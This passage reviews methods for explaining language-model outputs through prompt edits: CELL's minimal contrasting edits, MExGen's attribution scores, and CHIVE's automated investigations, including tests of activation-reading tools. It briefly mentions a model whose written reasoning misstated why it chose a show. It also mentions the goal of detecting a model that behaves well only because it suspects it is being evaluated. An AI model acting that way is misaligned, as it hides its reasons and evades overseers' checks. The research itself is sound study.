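Luss and colleagues avoid grouping by comparing two responses at a time. Their method, CELL, looks for the smallest edit to a prompt $x_0$ that produces a sufficiently different response. With $M(x)$ for the model's response to $x$, the edited prompt must satisfy

$$g(x_0, M(x_0), M(x)) \geq \delta$$

The user chooses the scoring function $g$ and the threshold $\delta$ before the search. These divide all possible responses into those that contrast with the original response and those that don't. The division is different for every original response, whereas a toxicity classifier applies the same division to every prompt.

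They use three scoring functions. The preference score comes from a language model trained to predict which of two replies is more helpful. If it gives the original reply a probability of 0.67 and the new one 0.33, the score is 0.34. The contradiction score is the probability that the new response contradicts the original, minus the probability that the original contradicts itself, which should be close to zero. The third score, for summaries, rewards similar inputs with dissimilar outputs:

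$$0.2a + 0.8(1 - b)$$

Here $a$ is the BLEU similarity between the two inputs and $b$ is the BLEU similarity between the two summaries, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

CELL masks part of the prompt, as Goethals and colleagues do, but a second model then fills the gap with new words. This avoids the visible blanks that may have made their models treat a prompt as a school exercise. The simpler version, m-CELL, replaces each part of the prompt in turn, runs the model on every edited prompt, and scores the responses. If none passes the threshold, it keeps the best edit and tries the remaining parts. For $n$ parts this takes up to $n(n+1)/2$ edited prompts. If each word is a part, that is 78 for a 12-word prompt and 80,200 for a 400-word article.

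The full version works within a limit on the number of model calls. It starts from several edited prompts, some made from the original and others from prompts it has already tried. It tests a few variants of each, then repeatedly narrows the search to fewer prompts and tests more variants of those. On news articles, the number of calls levelled off as the articles got longer.

After the first round, the simpler version's published pseudocode compares each new response with the response to the partly edited prompt rather than with the original response. A new response that contradicts the intermediate one may therefore agree with the original.

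Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts about moral questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Edit size is the number of word changes divided by prompt length.

| Words masked together | Less preferred response found | Average size of edit | Contradictory response found | Average size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.16 | 58% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.21 | 71% | 0.26 |
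| 3 | 95% | 0.29 | 68% | 0.32 |

In a 20-word prompt, an edit of size 0.16 changes about three words. CELL found less preferred responses more often than contradictory ones, but these successes are less impressive because the preference score rates both responses as replies to the original prompt. If an edit turns a question about tax into one about taxis, an excellent answer about taxis will score lower than almost any answer about tax.

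Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with asking a model to write the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* covers only classification, so its prompts can name the opposite label as the target. Because a free response has no opposite label, Luss and colleagues asked Llama for the smallest edit to the prompt that would make the new response contradict the old one. This worked for 12% to 15% of prompts, depending on how random the sampling was, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL.

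CELL had an advantage in the comparison because it tries many edits and keeps one that works, while Llama had a single attempt with no feedback. Some of CELL's contradictions may also be due to sampling. Its success rate was 75% at the least random setting and 84% at the most random, which is consistent with this explanation.

In one published counterfactual explanation, changing "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism" produced what Luss and colleagues describe as the opposite answer. In another, the model gave an informative answer when the prompt asked about the most important part of its job instead of the worst. Both edits change the question, so a different answer may be right. The same is true of the counterfactual explanations they produce by applying CELL to conversations. One reply was urgent because the assistant's previous turn mentioned that the user's roommate was harming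 themself. When CELL edited that turn, the reply became less urgent, as it should if there is no longer an emergency.

The contradiction score could also find adversarial pairs for factual questions, though not for stories, if the edits were limited to paraphrases. Contradictory answers to two paraphrases of the same question can't both be right, so the pair would expose a mistake without a gold label to show which answer was wrong.

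### What a drop in similarity tells a reader

A score can also show how much each part of an input matters, without any search for a flip. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present a framework for this called MExGen. It first needs a function $S$ that turns the output into a number, such as its similarity to the original output. In the simplest version, the importance of part $s$ is the drop in that number when one removes or replaces the part:

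$$\xi_s = S(M(x)) - S(M(x^{(s)}))$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the input without part $s$ in its original form. If the similarity falls from 1 to 0.6 for one sentence and to 0.95 for another, their scores are 0.4 and 0.05.

Testing one part at a time can miss information that appears in two places, because the model still has the other copy. C-LIME instead changes several parts at once, in many combinations. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the similarity based on which parts are intact, and each part's coefficient is its importance. To reduce model calls on long documents, MExGen scores whole sentences first, then only the phrases or words in the most important sentences.

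In one example, the model summarised a news item about skeletal remains. MExGen traced "further skeletal remains" to the same words in the article, and "motorway" to "M54", the name of a road. The second link is more useful because a reader couldn't find it by looking for copied words.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several ways of turning text into numbers. One uses the probability that the model would still produce the original output. The others compare only the output texts, using embeddings, BERTScore or an entailment classifier. To test the explanations, they removed the highest-ranked parts of the input first and measured how quickly the score fell. On summaries by a small model, their C-LIME method scored 14.7 and an existing method scored 10.7 (higher is better). On question answering, the results were closer, at 61.2 and 59.4.

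These tests used the same score to rank the parts and to measure the damage from removing them. When the researchers also judged explanations by other scores, each explanation generally did best on the score used to produce it. The ranking therefore reflects how the score works as well as how the model works. The probability-based version held up best across different scores. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared highlighted articles, significantly more thought the BERTScore version explained the summary better. The researchers caution that this measures how faithful people find an explanation, which may differ from how faithful it is.

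A drop in similarity tells the reader that the output depends on a part of the input, but not how the output changed. Suppose that the original summary is "Police found human remains near the M54", and that three edits to the article lead to these summaries:

| New summary | What changed | Words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Officers discovered bones beside a motorway | wording | none |
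| Police found no human remains near the M54 | the main fact | all |
| Police closed the M54 on Monday | topic | a few |

A score based on shared words would rate the harmless rewording as the largest change and the false denial as the smallest. Comparing embeddings might show that the rewording keeps the original meaning, but a single similarity score still couldn't distinguish a change of topic from a mistake.

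CELL at least shows the reader the new response, and its preference and contradiction scores indicate what kind of difference to look for. MExGen highlights words in the input but doesn't show what the model would have written without them. It is therefore useful for checking where a summary's content came from, but less useful for explaining why the model wrote one thing rather than another.

### Naming a behaviour after reading the responses

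Every score so far requires the user to know beforehand what kind of difference matters. The researchers behind *Would this change your answer?*, a paper from August 2026, instead have a language model read the responses and look for anything unexpected. Their system, CHIVE, works as follows:

1. Sample 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read all 30 and rate from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour is. If the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of responses, the model writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it. This question stays fixed from then on.
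3. Run 5 to 15 experiments. Each edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for each one.
4. Have a judge review the experiments and rate from 1 to 10 how well they support the proposed explanation. The evaluation data include only investigations with an average rating of at least 8.

After seeing the original responses, but before anyone edits the prompt, a language model writes a question with two possible answers. These two answers define the output partition. An investigation costs about \$1.90 in Opus fees.

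The main example is the random-number function mentioned earlier. Google's Gemma-3-27B explains a script that contains it under the name `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. These are the results of some of the experiments:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range | Change in percentage points |
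|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% | −83 |
| Rename only `min` to `offset` | 7% | −80 |
| Rename only `max` to `a` | 17% | −70 |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | −43 |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% | −30 |
| Add a comment explaining both parameters | 73% | −13 |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |

The first edit cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. The pattern across the other names supports the idea that Gemma relies on what the names suggest instead of following the arithmetic. Even a comment explaining the parameters barely helps.

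This is close to an ideal adversarial explanation of free text. Renaming the parameters doesn't change what the function does, so the correct range stays the same, but Gemma's answer goes from usually wrong to almost never wrong. Here the original prompt causes the mistake and the edit removes it, but one can read the pair in either direction.

The answer to the fixed question is "no" both when a response gives the right range and when it gives no range at all. According to the investigator's report, Gemma identified the right range about 97% of the time after the renaming, but that figure may be the share of "no" verdicts. Checking whether any of the 30 responses left the range out would require reading them.

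CHIVE can also handle stories, because the question can concern a single property. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The story stayed a comedy when an edit changed "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt to "I love being accepted". In another case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show came first in the list, but in only 4 when it came last. In its written reasoning, the model had attributed the choice to the show's popularity.

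The researchers turn the experiments into claims about whether an edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by 15 or fewer. They leave out changes in between, such as the 43-point drop when the prompt asked Gemma to find bugs. The investigator was less careful with that result and reported it as evidence against the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful, although asking for bugs had halved the error rate.

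Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions. The first, which removes the most claims, drops behaviours without a concrete cause. In a typical case, the main character of a generated story changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. The researchers think such effects may eventually be explainable, but don't expect anyone to predict them now. The second filter repeats each experiment from a description of the edit and drops effects that depend on the exact wording. The third drops edits that change several things at once. The second and third filters each keep about 90% of the claims. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after all the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims.

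These filters suit a test of prediction, but they would remove some adversarial examples. When replacing "best" with "finest" changes a film review's predicted label to negative, the change also has no apparent reason and depends on the exact word, which is why it reveals a fault. Changing a character's name from "Sarah" to "Anna" doesn't reveal a fault, because neither name is wrong. For adversarial explanations, a better filter would keep unstable behaviour when one of the results is wrong.

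### Predicting the effect of an edit

Luss and colleagues did not ask people to predict a model's responses from CELL's explanations, because they considered this impossible. Predicting a whole response is hard, but whether an edit will change one named behaviour is a yes-or-no question. The CHIVE researchers used their claims to test whether three tools help to answer such questions.

All three tools read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels. A predictor model received the prompt, Gemma's response and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also query one of the tools up to five times.

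The table gives the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

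None of the tools improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers got the same result when they explained Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, and when they removed the filters. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. In a subset of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included this causal link for only three.

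The researchers also trained models on the experiments to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. These models improved substantially and roughly matched Opus 4.8 on new investigations. But a model trained on the same data about a different model predicted that model's behaviour just as well, so the skill doesn't seem to come from special access to a model's own workings.

Training models to explain their behaviour in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger models because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. This test resembles the one Madsen and colleagues wanted for adversarial examples, except that the readers were language models instead of people. The findings suggest that a written explanation is a poor substitute for the edits and their measured results.

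The researchers acknowledge that predicting the result of an edit has no direct use, because anyone who can sample from the model can run the edit. They intend the test as a stand-in for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Results for behaviours with a clean cause in the prompt may not carry over to those cases. The tools could only read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment, and other kinds of tool might do better. The researchers also expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured effects as the standard of truth.

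### Why the original prompt needs fresh samples too

Choosing a behaviour after reading the responses makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. Thirty stories have hundreds of traits that a reader could notice, such as a name, a setting or a sad ending. Suppose that there are 200 independent traits, each with a true rate of 20%. The chance that any given trait appears in at least 12 of the 30 stories is about 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 200 does is

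$$1 - 0.9905^{200} \approx 85\%$$

A reader who picks that trait will record a rate of 40% or more, and an irrelevant edit will appear to halve it, much as with the prompts that Goethals and colleagues chose for their high scores. Fresh samples for the edited prompt don't prevent this mistake, because the original batch's rate was high by chance. The reader also has to sample the original prompt again after settling on the question, and use the new rate as the baseline.

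CHIVE uses only the first of these precautions. It generates new responses for every edit, but it takes the baseline rate from the same 30 responses in which the screening model detected the behaviour, so some baselines are probably too high.

The 50-point threshold makes this problem much less serious. If the true rate is 50% for both prompts, two independent batches of 30 will differ by at least 50 points only about once in 7,400 comparisons. Choosing a behaviour for its high rate makes a false result more likely than that, but a baseline that is high by chance would rarely be enough on its own to reach the threshold. Repeating the edits also helps, since a fall caused by chance in the edited prompt's batch should disappear. For `randomNum`, the 87% baseline is unlikely to be due to chance, because Gemma also made the mistake in 93% of responses when it saw the function alone with its original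 names, though this is only a partial check.

Even when fresh samples show that an edit changes a behaviour, they don't measure how common such behaviours are. The screening model picks out surprising responses, and the filters then tend to keep those with a clear cause. The share of CHIVE's investigations that end in a neat explanation therefore doesn't indicate how much of a model's ordinary output could be explained this way. Estimating that would require choosing responses at random and also reporting the investigations that fail.
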